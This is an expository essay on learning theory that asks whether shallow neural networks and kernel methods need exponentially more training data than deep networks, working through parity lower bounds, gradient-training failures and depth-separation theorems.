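# Do shallow learners need exponentially more training data than deep ones?

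## What the claim says, and what would count as evidence for it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match the correct answers in a set of examples. Shalev-Shwartz (2014) recounts in *On the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning* that neural networks were popular in the 1970s and 1980s, lost ground to simpler methods in the 1990s, and came back after 2006, when researchers proposed new ways to train deep ones. During this comeback, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* that depth matters because shallow models can be very inefficient in the number of computing elements and training examples they need.

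In its strong form, the claim is that shallow models need exponentially more training examples than deep ones. If each additional input variable doubles the number of examples a shallow model needs, it needs about a million examples for 20 variables and about a trillion for 40. If a deep model's needs grow as the cube of the number of variables, it needs only 8,000 and 64,000. A proof that a shallow network needs a great many computing elements does not by itself prove that it needs a great many examples.

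### What a network computes

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, possibly adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014, *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*). The usual activation function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

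Units sit in layers. Each hidden layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs, and the output layer forms a final weighted sum. With one hidden layer of m units, the whole network is

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m·ReLU(w_m·x + b_m),

where x is the list of d input variables, w_j·x is a weighted sum of them, and training sets all the a's, b's and w's. The number m is the width of the layer. The depth is the number of layers. A network with one hidden layer is a two-layer network, because the count includes the output layer, and much of the theory writes "depth-2" for it. Two hidden layers make a three-layer, or depth-3, network.

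Without the activation function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With ReLU as the activation function, two units are enough to bend a line, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x. When the input is a single variable, each hidden unit adds at most one bend, so the graph of a two-layer network of width m is a connected line with at most m bends. Extra width allows more bends along the line, while extra depth applies the activation function to functions that are already bent and can bend them again.

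Two-layer networks are not the only shallow learners. A kernel method predicts with

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_nK(x, x_n),

where x₁ to x_n are the training examples, K is a fixed measure of similarity, and training chooses only b and the coefficients α. This amounts to a network with one hidden layer whose units never change. Kernel methods were the main target of Bengio and LeCun's criticism.

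### Errors on old data and on new data

Suppose inputs arrive at random from a fixed source and a target function supplies the correct labels. A predictor's training error is its average error on the training examples, and its test error is its expected error on a new example from the same source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls these the empirical risk and the population risk. We care about the population risk but can compute only the empirical risk.

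A learner can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new inputs. A lookup table, for example, stores every training example, so its training error is zero, but it can do no better than guess on any other input. With 30 yes-or-no variables, there are about a billion possible inputs, and a million examples cover less than a thousandth of them.

The sample complexity of a learning rule is the smallest number n such that the rule, given n random examples, returns a predictor with test error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. "Learning rule" here means the entire procedure that turns examples into a predictor, including the family of functions it considers, any penalty on the weights, and the training algorithm. Sample complexity is a property of the rule and the target together, not of a trained network.

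### Three sources of error

A learner can fail because its model cannot express the target, because the data do not determine the target, or because training does not find it. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, turn this into a sum. The gap between a learner's test error and the best achievable test error is

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

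Approximation error is the error of the function in the family that best matches the target. Estimation error comes from choosing a function using a finite sample rather than full knowledge of the target. Optimization error comes from an algorithm stopping at weights that fit the sample less well than the best available ones.

Of these, only estimation error clearly depends on the amount of data. If a narrow two-layer network cannot express the target, its test error stays high however many examples it trains on. Such a failure is evidence about depth, but it doesn't measure how much data the network needs.

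Given enough units, however, a two-layer network can express nearly anything. The universal approximation theorem covers every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, ReLU included. On any closed and bounded region, two-layer networks of growing width come as close as one likes to any continuous function. Zhao gives a construction for one variable that shows where the units go. Take a target on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 10, and ask for an error of at most 0.01. Cut the interval into 1,000 pieces. Give each breakpoint a unit that switches on when the input passes it and that adds the change in the target's value since the previous breakpoint. The sum is a staircase that stays within 0.01 of the target. (These units are on-off switches; ReLU units build ramps instead of steps.)

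A grid with the same spacing in d dimensions has 1,000^d cells, or a billion when d = 3. This count applies to one construction and is not a lower bound for shallow networks in general. By Barron's theorem, which Zhao also presents, a two-layer network with k hidden units can achieve a squared error of order 1/k without a grid if the target's frequency content is suitably limited. So shallow networks can approximate some high-dimensional targets with relatively few units, but universal approximation does not establish which ones.

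Optimization error is harder to determine. Shalev-Shwartz cites a 1992 result of Blum and Rivest that deciding whether a two-layer network with three hidden units can fit a given sample perfectly is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the training error, still often does well in practice. Livni and colleagues add that networks larger than necessary are easier to train. Two rules with the same architecture can therefore learn quite different things from the same examples.

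### How many examples are enough

The amount of data that a learner needs depends in part on how many functions it has to choose among. Suppose that the family H is finite, that some member of it labels every input correctly, and that the rule returns any member with zero training error. Consider one bad function, with test error above ε. It labels a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad functions, and the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

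n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

On a computer, every network architecture defines a finite family of functions. A network with 10,000 32-bit weights has 320,000 bits, so it can represent at most 2^320,000 different functions, and ln|H| is at most 320,000 × 0.693, or about 221,800. With ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) adds only 4.6. Dividing the sum by ε gives about 22 million examples.

That number is sufficient but not necessary. The proof counts every bad function as a separate risk and ignores that the rule may favor some of the functions that fit over others. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) points out that such networks can fit arbitrary labels on the training set, and that their size alone gives no meaningful guarantee about new data.

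The bound guarantees that few examples suffice for a network with few weights, but it doesn't give the number of examples that a network with many weights needs. For some targets, a shallow network needs exponentially many units and therefore exponentially many weights, but it doesn't follow from the bound that it also needs exponentially many examples.

The bound can be used to show that a modest number of examples is enough for a deep network. Livni and colleagues show that any function a computer program (formally, a Turing machine) computes in T steps can also be computed by a network with depth of order T and size of order T². Roughly, each layer holds the contents of the computer's memory at one moment, and the next layer carries out one step. Shalev-Shwartz gives the sample complexity of this class of networks as order T². For example, suppose a program computes a target function of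 100 yes-or-no variables in 100², or 10,000, steps. Up to a constant factor, 10⁸ examples are then enough to learn it, although there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

A learner that excludes no functions in advance gets no such saving. Shalev-Shwartz notes that if the family contains every function on the inputs, the sample complexity is at least of the order of the number of inputs. This applies to deep learners too, so an exponential gap between shallow and deep learners can exist only for targets that suit the deep learner's family or preferences.

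The T² figure also holds only if the rule finds a network that fits, which is a demanding condition. Livni and colleagues show that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn even two-layer networks in the worst case. The figure covers only deep networks, so it doesn't show whether a shallow rule would need more examples for the same targets.

### The curse of dimensionality

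Some shallow rules do pay an exponential price, and the classical example has nothing to do with networks. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point by averaging the labels of nearby training examples, with weights that fall off with distance. A bandwidth σ sets how near is near. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, quote the standard formula for its expected error, leaving aside noise in the labels themselves:

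error = C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴.

The term C₁/(nσ^d) is the random error from averaging too few neighbours, since a neighbourhood of radius σ holds a share of the data proportional to σ^d. The term C₂σ⁴ is the distortion from averaging over points that are too far away. Reducing σ lowers the distortion but raises the random error. The total error is smallest when σ is proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and it then shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d)).

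In one dimension, n₁ examples thus give an error of order n₁^(−4/5). Setting n^(−4/(4+d)) equal to this and solving for n, one finds that the same error in d dimensions takes about n₁^((4+d)/5) examples, if one ignores the constants. Starting from 100 examples in one dimension:

| Input dimension d | Examples for the same error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 10,000 |
| 11 | 1,000,000 |
| 16 | 100,000,000 |

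Theorists call this the curse of dimensionality. Bengio and colleagues note, however, that if the data lie on a smooth, lower-dimensional surface inside the input space, the curse depends on the dimension of that surface. Photographs with a million pixels, for example, may lie on a surface with fewer than a million dimensions.

The curse alone is not evidence for depth, because it affects rules that rely only on smoothness, the assumption that nearby inputs have similar labels. If the target has no regularity beyond smoothness, extra layers have nothing more to exploit. Bengio and colleagues point to functions that have more regularity, such as the sine function and parity (whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even). These functions can vary arbitrarily much, yet a very short program computes them, and a learner that prefers short programs would need few examples. The case for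 depth depends on deep networks having some useful preference of this kind, and on that preference suiting real targets.

### Why the final network cannot settle the question

As a claim about architectures, the statement that two-layer networks need exponentially more data than deep ones is easy to disprove.

A two-layer network with at most 2^d ReLU units can compute any function f on d bits exactly. For each of the 2^d patterns u, the network has a unit that outputs 1 on u and 0 on every other pattern. For u = (1, 0, 1), this unit can be ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). The sum inside it is 1 at (1, 0, 1), and each wrong bit lowers the sum by 1, so the unit outputs 0 on every other pattern. The unit for u has output weight f(u), so the weighted sum of all the units equals f on every input.

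Once a deep network f has been trained on n examples, we can run it on all 2^d patterns, record its outputs, and use them to build the two-layer network just described. This network makes the same predictions as f, so it has the same test error, and building it requires no labels beyond the original n. At d = 20 it has about a million units, which is practical. At d = 100 it could have 10³⁰, which would take far too much memory and time but still no more labeled data.

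Real-valued inputs change only the details. By universal approximation, a two-layer network can match the deep one to within any chosen tolerance on a bounded region. For ReLU networks, the match can be exact if "shallow" may mean a few layers rather than strictly two. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023) proves that every deep ReLU network computes the same function as some shallow one, and gives an algorithm for computing the shallow network's weights.

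Training a deep network and then flattening it is a learning rule that produces a two-layer network. It needs only as many examples as the deep network does, so no theorem can show that learning an accurate two-layer network requires exponentially more examples than learning a deep one. A two-layer network can also be turned into a deep one with the same predictions, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z lets the extra layers pass numbers along unchanged.

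A lower bound on data must concern a learning rule, not only the final architecture. One may fairly object that flattening is a cheat, because a person who sets out to train a shallow network does not normally train a deep one first. But that objection is about how the network was produced, which is a fact about the learning rule.

### Restrictions that give the claim content

Researchers usually restrict the shallow learner through its number of units, the size of its weights, or its training algorithm.

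The oldest approach is to limit the number of units. *The role of depth* (NYU Tandon course notes, 2022) covers only networks of "reasonable" width because two-layer networks of exponential width can represent almost anything. If a target needs more units than the limit allows, a shallow network is left with an approximation error that no amount of data removes. To derive a required number of examples from this, one has to let the width grow with the data or argue from the number of weights, but the finite-class bound does not justify the argument from weights.

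Parkinson and colleagues object that results about width do not apply to networks of unlimited width, so they restrict the weights instead. Their learners, Alice with two-layer networks and Bob with three-layer ones, may use as many units as they like, but each looks for a network that both fits the sample and has a small sum of squared weights. For one family of targets, they prove that Bob can learn from few examples while Alice needs exponentially more. The flattened version of Bob's network is available to Alice, but this does not close the gap, because she rejects it whenever another two-layer network fits the sample equally well with smaller weights.

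Fixing the training algorithm is the most specific restriction. The algorithm might be gradient descent from small random weights, or a kernel method that trains only the output coefficients. Even if the family can represent a target with a modest number of weights, the algorithm may need many examples to find it. A gap under one of these restrictions need not hold under another, so each case below includes the restriction that applies.

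Whatever the restriction, a proof of an exponential gap needs a lower bound for the shallow rule and an upper bound for the deep rule, on the same targets. An exponential upper bound for the shallow rule is not enough, since a better analysis might lower it. "Exponential" describes growth with d, so an experiment that compares the learners on a single data set cannot show it. An experimenter has to build a family of targets, increase d step by step, and record at each step how many examples each learner needs to reach the same test error. Even then, the measurements cover only the values of d that are feasible to test, and over a short range a steep polynomial can look much like an exponential.

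## Parity and Gaussian kernels: the first form of the claim

The first proofs behind the claim concern kernel methods whose measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²),

which equals 1 at the training example xᵢ and falls towards 0 as x moves away from it. The width σ sets how fast it falls. The kernel is local: each example affects predictions mainly in its own neighbourhood. A trained Gaussian kernel machine is therefore a landscape of bumps and dips, each with its peak at a training example. The examples with non-zero coefficients are its centres. Support vector machines (SVMs), among the most widely studied classifiers of the early 2000s, often took this form, with the sign of f(x) as the predicted class.

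Bengio and colleagues argued in 2005 that such a machine needs about as many examples as the target has variations, even if a very short rule generates them all. They gave two results for Gaussian kernels.

### Sign changes along a line

Along a straight line through the input space, the squared distance from a point to a centre is the squared distance from that point to the centre's projection onto the line, plus a fixed amount. Each d-dimensional Gaussian in f therefore becomes a one-dimensional Gaussian times a constant on that line. With k centres, f is then a sum of at most k one-dimensional Gaussians plus the constant b. Schmitt proved in 2002 that such a sum has at most 2k zeros. If the output has to change sign 2k times along some line, the machine needs at least k centres, and every centre is a training example.

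Suppose a sine wave separates two classes and a line crosses it 19 times. The machine then needs at least 10 centres. If the wave continues until the line has crossed it 1,900 times, the machine needs at least 950 centres, even though the formula for the wave does not get longer.

The bound applies only to a learner that has to reproduce all these crossings. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux point out in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), the longer technical report behind the paper, that if most inputs lie far from the wave, a straight boundary through its middle may be good enough. Two Gaussians can produce that boundary.

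The report offers a conjecture about local kernels in general. Suppose N balls cover the relevant region, each so small that the decision boundary can hardly bend inside it. If each ball needs k examples of its own, the total is kN. When the region has radius R and the balls have radius r, N can be as large as (R/r)^d. If R is twice r and d = 20, that is about a million balls.

### Parity on the corners of a cube

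The second result is a theorem about parity, the function that labels a string of d bits +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Each string is a corner of a d-dimensional cube. Flipping any single bit flips the label, so every corner has the opposite label to all d of its nearest neighbours. Bengio and colleagues proved that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least 2^(d−1) centres to give every corner the right sign, if the centres are on corners of the cube and all have the same width.

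The proof starts with machines that have no constant b. In these, every corner must have a non-zero coefficient with the same sign as its label. With one bit there are two corners, 0 (label +1) and 1 (label −1), with coefficients α₀ and α₁. Let γ be the kernel's value at distance 1, a number between 0 and 1. The machine gets both signs right only if

α₀ + γα₁ > 0 and α₁ + γα₀ < 0.

The second inequality rules out both coefficients being zero or positive, and the first rules out both being zero or negative. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives (1 − γ)(α₀ − α₁) > 0, so α₀ is positive and α₁ is negative.

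For more bits, split the cube into a lower half, where the last bit is 0, and an upper half, where it is 1. At any corner of the lower half, the Gaussian around an upper corner equals γ times the Gaussian around the corner directly below it. On the lower half, f is therefore a machine for d − 1 bits, with one coefficient α₀ + γα₁ for each vertical pair of corners. This smaller machine also solves parity, so if the result holds for d − 1 bits, α₀ + γα₁ has the sign of the lower corner's label. Likewise, on the upper half, α₁ + γα₀ has the sign of the upper corner's label, which is the opposite. These are the one-bit inequalities with the signs possibly swapped, so the result holds for d bits.

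With the constant b restored, at least 2^(d−1) coefficients must be non-zero. Every corner has the same number of other corners at each distance, so equal Gaussians on all 2^d corners add up to the same height at every corner. On the corners, b therefore equals a sum of Gaussians that all have some coefficient β, and it can be replaced by adding β to every original coefficient. If fewer than 2^(d−1) of the original coefficients were non-zero, more than half of the corners would have coefficient 0. Exactly half of all corners are even, so these would include at least one even and one odd corner. Both would have coefficient β after the change, which is impossible because one needs a positive coefficient and the other a negative one.

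For d = 20, the machine needs at least 524,288 centres, and therefore as many examples, which is half of all possible inputs. Each further bit doubles the number. The bound is exact, since a negative constant and one positive Gaussian on each even corner solve the problem with 2^(d−1) centres.

The theorem does not rule out that a learner allowed to get some corners wrong could manage with far fewer examples. In Bengio and colleagues' experiments, however, SVMs never did better than chance on new inputs. One SVM, trained on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits, got 90% of its test inputs wrong. Nearly 90% of the test strings differed in just one bit from their nearest training example, and with a narrow kernel the SVM copied that example's label.

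Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, extended the result to test error. They studied kernel ridge regression, which fits the coefficients by least squares with a penalty, and measured how much the average prediction overlaps with the target, where 1 is complete overlap. The overlaps for a complete set of mutually uncorrelated targets sum to at most n, the number of examples. For any rotation-invariant kernel, one that depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, the overlap with d-bit parity is at most n/2^(d−1). The mean squared error is at least (1 − overlap)², and always answering 0 would give an error of 1. Reducing the error to 0.25 for d = 20 therefore takes at least 262,144 examples.

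A better kernel is of limited help unless the target is built into it. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) describes a kernel for 11-bit parity that falls off very sharply and exploits the label's flipping when all 11 bits flip. This kernel did far better than a standard network's kernel. But it still depends only on the angle between inputs, so the bound of Simon and colleagues applies, and the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the number of bits. Someone who already knows the target can choose K(x, x′) = parity(x)·parity(x′), which is not rotation-invariant, and learn parity from one example.

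### From local kernels to shallow architectures

Two years later, Bengio and LeCun widened the criticism from local kernels to shallow architectures. They counted three designs as shallow: trained weighted sums of fixed features, kernel machines, and networks with one hidden layer of simple trained units.

Bengio and LeCun had two arguments. The first is about shallowness and rests on a result from circuit theory that some functions a small circuit can compute need exponentially many gates if the circuit has one layer fewer. It applies to many kinds of shallow circuit, but it concerns the number of gates rather than the number of training examples. The second is about locality and rests on the Gaussian kernel theorems. These do concern the number of examples, but Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that the theorems are limited in scope and mostly cover specific kernels.

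They extended the argument from gates to examples by reasoning that if a shallow representation of a concept needs exponentially many elements, the number of examples needed to learn it "may also be impractical". This step is sound for a kernel machine, because each centre is a training example, so a lower bound on centres is also a lower bound on data. In a two-layer network, training can set a hidden unit's weights to any values, so a lower bound on units does not by itself imply one on examples.

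One of Bengio and LeCun's examples favours a shallow network. Suppose an image contains two small motifs, each of which can appear at any of D positions. A kernel machine needs a template for every combination of positions, or D² templates. A network with one hidden layer of small-patch detectors needs only D detectors for each motif. With D = 1,000, that is a million templates against 2,000 detectors. Bengio and LeCun concluded that the limitations of kernel machines come from locality as well as shallowness.

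### Parity with about d units

A shallow model also needs far fewer units for parity if their centres can be placed anywhere. Bengio and colleagues solve it with d + 1 Gaussians whose centres are equally spaced along the diagonal from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner, with coefficients that alternate between +1 and −1. A corner with s ones projects onto the diagonal exactly at centre number s, counting from 0. If the Gaussians are narrow enough, that centre determines the sign of the output, and the model classifies every corner correctly. For d = 20, this takes 21 Gaussians instead of 524,288. The model has the same depth as before, but most of its centres are not possible inputs and so cannot be training examples.

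Ordinary two-layer networks can do the same, because parity depends only on the number of ones, s. The function

1 − 2·ReLU(s) + 4·ReLU(s − 1) − 4·ReLU(s − 2) + …

with one ReLU term for each whole number from 0 to d − 1, takes the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on as s rises. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, state the general result: for the parity of any k of the input bits, k + 1 ReLU units suffice, and the weights stay modest in size.

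Bengio and LeCun knew of a two-layer solution with d on-off threshold units, but its output weights were as large as 2^d, about a million for 20 bits. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that such large weights are unnecessary by giving a construction for k bits with k + 1 threshold units and output weights no larger than 1. So neither the number of units nor the size of the weights is a reason to expect two-layer networks to need exponentially many examples for parity.

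### Finding an unknown subset

Full parity is a single function, so a learner that starts with that function needs no data. Subset parity is a fairer test because the learner isn't told the target. The label depends on whether the number of ones within some unknown subset of the d bits is even, and the learner has to find out which of the 2^d subsets it is.

Linear algebra solves this problem with very few examples. Let c_j be 1 if bit j belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise, and write the label as 0 for even and 1 for odd. Each example is then a linear equation in the c's, modulo 2. With three bits, suppose the input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0:

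c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0 (modulo 2).

The first and third equations give c₃ = 1, the second then gives c₂ = 0, and the first gives c₁ = 1, so the subset consists of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination solves the equations in the same way for any d. A wrong subset agrees with a random example half the time, so after d + 10 examples the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below 2^d/2^(d+10), or about one in a thousand. Thirty examples are therefore enough for d = 20.

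Kernel methods need far more examples. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short proof that covers every kernel, local or not. With n training inputs, a kernel method can only return weighted sums of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which do not depend on the labels. The 2^d subset parities are mutually uncorrelated, so n functions can capture at most a fraction n/2^d of them on average. To guarantee an expected squared error of at most ε on every subset parity, a kernel method therefore needs at least (1 − ε)2^d examples. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 944,000, compared with 30 for linear algebra. If only subsets of exactly k bits are allowed, the bound falls to (1 − ε) times the number of such subsets, of which there are only 1,140 for d = 20 and k = 3. The bound therefore grows exponentially with d only if k also grows with d.

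This exponential gap in data is proved, but depth does not cause it. Once elimination has found the subset, one can write the answer as a two-layer network with at most 21 ReLU units. The whole procedure therefore learns a small two-layer network from 30 examples.

The method needs clean labels, because a single wrong label can corrupt the whole system of equations. As Zhao notes, parity with noisy labels is a different problem. The best-known algorithm for it, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes subexponential time, which is still more than polynomial. Noise mainly makes the computation harder. At a fixed noise rate below one half, a learner with unlimited time could compare all 2^d subsets with the data and would need only on the order of d examples.

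### Gradient training fails at any depth

Practitioners train networks by gradient descent, which is bad at learning parity. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 10d hidden units on random subset parities. The network was wide enough to express all of them, but its accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 training made no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time.

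Their explanation uses the same counting as Hsu's proof. With squared error, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average of h(x)·g(x), where h is the target and g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. For given weights, g is a fixed function, and the squares of these averages over all 2^d subset parities add up to the average of g². A typical squared average is therefore 1/2^d of the average of g². For d = 30, taking the square root gives a signal about 1/33,000 of the size of g. Extra layers change g, but the squares still add up to the average of g², so a deeper network has the same problem. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to any regular architecture and loss function, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned.

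*The subset parity learning problem*, an online explanation of the result, points out that the parities of two subsets are uncorrelated even if the subsets differ in only one element. A network that has found 19 of 20 relevant bits therefore still predicts no better than chance, so its accuracy can't improve gradually during training.

A small gradient alone does not prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) observes that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. Shoshani and Shamir proved that training fails for one specific procedure, gradient descent with added random noise on a two-layer ReLU network with standard random starting weights and a loss that measures correlation with the target. Even for one fixed target, such as the parity of all d bits, the network stays exponentially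 close to useless unless its width, the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large. They assume exact averages over all inputs, as if the learner had unlimited data, so this failure is what the previous section called optimization error, and more examples would not reduce it.

Two layers can be enough when the input distribution is tuned. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, studied parities of k bits, with k odd, on a distribution where the k relevant bits are all equal in half of the examples. In those examples each relevant bit equals the label, so the first gradient step strengthens the weights on the relevant bits and hardly changes the others. Many hidden units then respond to the sum of the relevant bits, and the output layer can assemble parity from them. Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network reaches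 a small error this way, while any linear predictor on fixed features needs a number of features or a weight size exponential in k. Both learners are shallow, so the gap comes from training the hidden features rather than from depth. The theorem also allows k to grow only about as fast as the tenth root of the number of input bits, and its lower bound is on features and weight size, not on the number of examples.

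The best evidence for depth here comes from networks whose structure suits parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that an appropriate LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory, can learn the parity of all the bits. Unrolled over d bits, an LSTM is a deep network that repeats the same step d times, and parity can be computed by repeatedly flipping a stored answer whenever the next bit is 1. Shoshani and Shamir also cite work by Abbe and colleagues in which gradient descent learns any parity on a contrived network that carries out Gaussian elimination. These successes depend on repeated steps or a built-in algorithm, and an ordinary deep network has neither. Kernel methods, whose features are fixed before they use the labels, provably need exponentially many examples to learn parity, but no comparable lower bound for two-layer networks separates them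 from deeper ones.

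## Rapidly oscillating functions: more units does not mean more data

A two-layer network needs only about d bends to compute parity. To find cases where a shallow network needs far more units than a deep one, theorists turned to functions that bend much more often. They proved very large gaps in the number of units, but a gap in units does not by itself imply a gap in training data.

### Folding a tent

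The simplest example has one input. For x between 0 and 1, the tent map is

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The tent map T rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. The graph of T(T(x)) has two tents, because T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and covers it again in reverse as x goes from ½ to 1. Each further application of T doubles the number of tents, so after k applications the graph has 2^(k−1) tents, made up of 2^k straight pieces with slopes of 2^k and −2^k.

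Each application of the tent map adds one hidden layer of two units to a deep network, so 40 hidden units compute the 20-fold tent map. A two-layer network with one input and w hidden units computes a function with at most w + 1 straight pieces. The 20-fold tent map has 1,048,576 pieces, so a two-layer network needs at least 1,048,575 hidden units to compute it.

Settling for an approximation hardly helps. Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) counts how often a function crosses the level ½. The crossings of the 20-fold tent map divide the line into 1,048,577 intervals, on which the map is alternately below and above ½. A two-layer network with 1,000 units has at most 1,001 pieces, and each piece crosses ½ at most once, so the network's crossings make at most 2,002 intervals. By Telgarsky's counting lemma, the network is on the wrong side of ½ throughout at least 49.8%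 of the tent map's intervals.

A ReLU network with l layers and m units in total has at most 2(2m/l)^l such intervals. Extra units increase the base of this power and extra layers increase the exponent, so adding depth produces oscillations with far fewer units than adding width does.

Telgarsky's general theorem holds for every whole number k and any number of inputs. Some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate with an average absolute error below 1/64 over the unit cube. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a 20-layer network can't get below that error even with a million units. The same holds for convolutional networks with ReLU and maximum units, and for sums of decision trees unless the trees have exponentially many nodes. The growth is exponential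 in k, not in the number of inputs, because the target function depends on only one input.

### Two layers against three

Telgarsky's deep network has thousands of layers. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) showed that one extra layer can matter as much when the number of inputs d is large. The target function is approximately radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the distance ‖x‖ from the origin. It consists of about d² thin shells centered there, each with a plus or minus sign.

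A three-layer network can easily approximate a radial function. Its first hidden layer approximates the squares x₁², …, x_d², whose sum is ‖x‖², and its second applies a one-variable function to that sum. But each hidden unit in a two-layer network varies in only one direction and is constant in all perpendicular directions.

Eldan and Shamir turn this contrast into a proof using Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves of different directions and frequencies. A single unit contains only waves along its own direction. Weighting the unit by a specially chosen input distribution spreads these waves into a tube of fixed radius around a line through the origin in frequency space. The target has strong high-frequency waves in every direction. At high frequencies, k tubes cover at most about k·e^(−d) of all directions, so a two-layer network with k units misses nearly all of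 the target's high-frequency waves unless k is exponentially large in d.

In the resulting theorem, a three-layer network of width proportional to d^(19/4) computes the target, while every two-layer network of width at most c·e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. The theorem holds for two-layer networks with weights of any size and for almost every activation function in use.

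*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gives a much shorter proof for a simpler target. The input is a pair of random unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions, and the target is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩), where ⟨x, x′⟩ is their inner product. For d = 20, the sine goes through 8,000 full periods as the inner product rises from −1 to 1. Low-degree polynomials can't approximate a function that oscillates this often, and Daniely proved that small two-layer networks can't approximate any function of the inner product that low-degree polynomials can't. A two-layer ReLU network with weights of at most 2^d needs a width of at least 2^(c·d·log d), for some constant c > 0. With three layers, a width of 16πd⁵/ε is enough for an error of ε. This is polynomial in d, though for d = 20 and ε = 0.1 it is about 1.6 billion units.

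A similar gap exists without the special input distributions. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026) proved it in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* for ordinary Gaussian inputs and the target sin(4π√d·‖x‖²), and checked all of their theorems in the proof assistant Lean. Their argument averages a single unit over all rotations of the input space. This almost cancels the unit's high-degree part, leaving an overlap of order 2^(−d/4) with the high-degree part of a radial target. At a small fixed error, a two-layer network whose weights grow no faster than d therefore needs a width of order 2^(d/4)/d², while a three-layer network needs a width of order d^(7/2).

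### Few examples for a million units

None of these theorems bounds the number of training examples, and the tent map shows why. Suppose a learner knows that the target is T applied between 1 and 100 times, and has to find out how many. Its examples are random points between 0 and 1, each labeled only by whether the target is above or below ½ at that point.

Any two of the 100 candidates agree on the label of a random point exactly half the time. Let u be the value of the candidate with fewer applications of T, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Replacing u by 1 − u flips that candidate's label but not the other's, because T(u) = T(1 − u). So after 17 examples, the chance that any of the 99 wrong candidates still fits is at most 99/2¹⁷, which is less than one in a thousand. The inputs do need enough digits to show which piece they fall on. If the labels give the exact value of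 the target, one example is almost surely enough, since two candidates are equal at only finitely many points.

If the answer is the 20-fold map, the learner can write it as a two-layer network with about a million units without any further examples. The network is as large as Telgarsky's bound requires, and 17 examples determined all of its weights.

Other rules that return two-layer networks do need a great many examples. One such rule joins neighbouring training points with straight lines, which gives a two-layer network with about one unit per example. This network misses most of the oscillations of the 20-fold tent map unless there are millions of examples. A bound on units does not predict this failure, because the rule has no limit on the number of units. The rule fails because of its bias toward straight lines, and a deep network trained with the same bias would fail too.

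Telgarsky does supply half of what a gap in data requires, in the form of an upper bound for deep networks. It concerns the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of examples that suffice for a learner in that family grows roughly in proportion to this number. For a ReLU network with p weights, l layers and m units, Telgarsky's bound is

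6p(l + 1)·(ln(2p(l + 1)) + ln(8em)).

When all weights are adjustable in the architecture that computes the 20-fold tent map, the bound is about 246,000. For the 40-fold map, the bound is about 1.06 million, even though the number of pieces grows from a million to a trillion. A deep learner that finds a network to fit its sample therefore needs only polynomially many examples.

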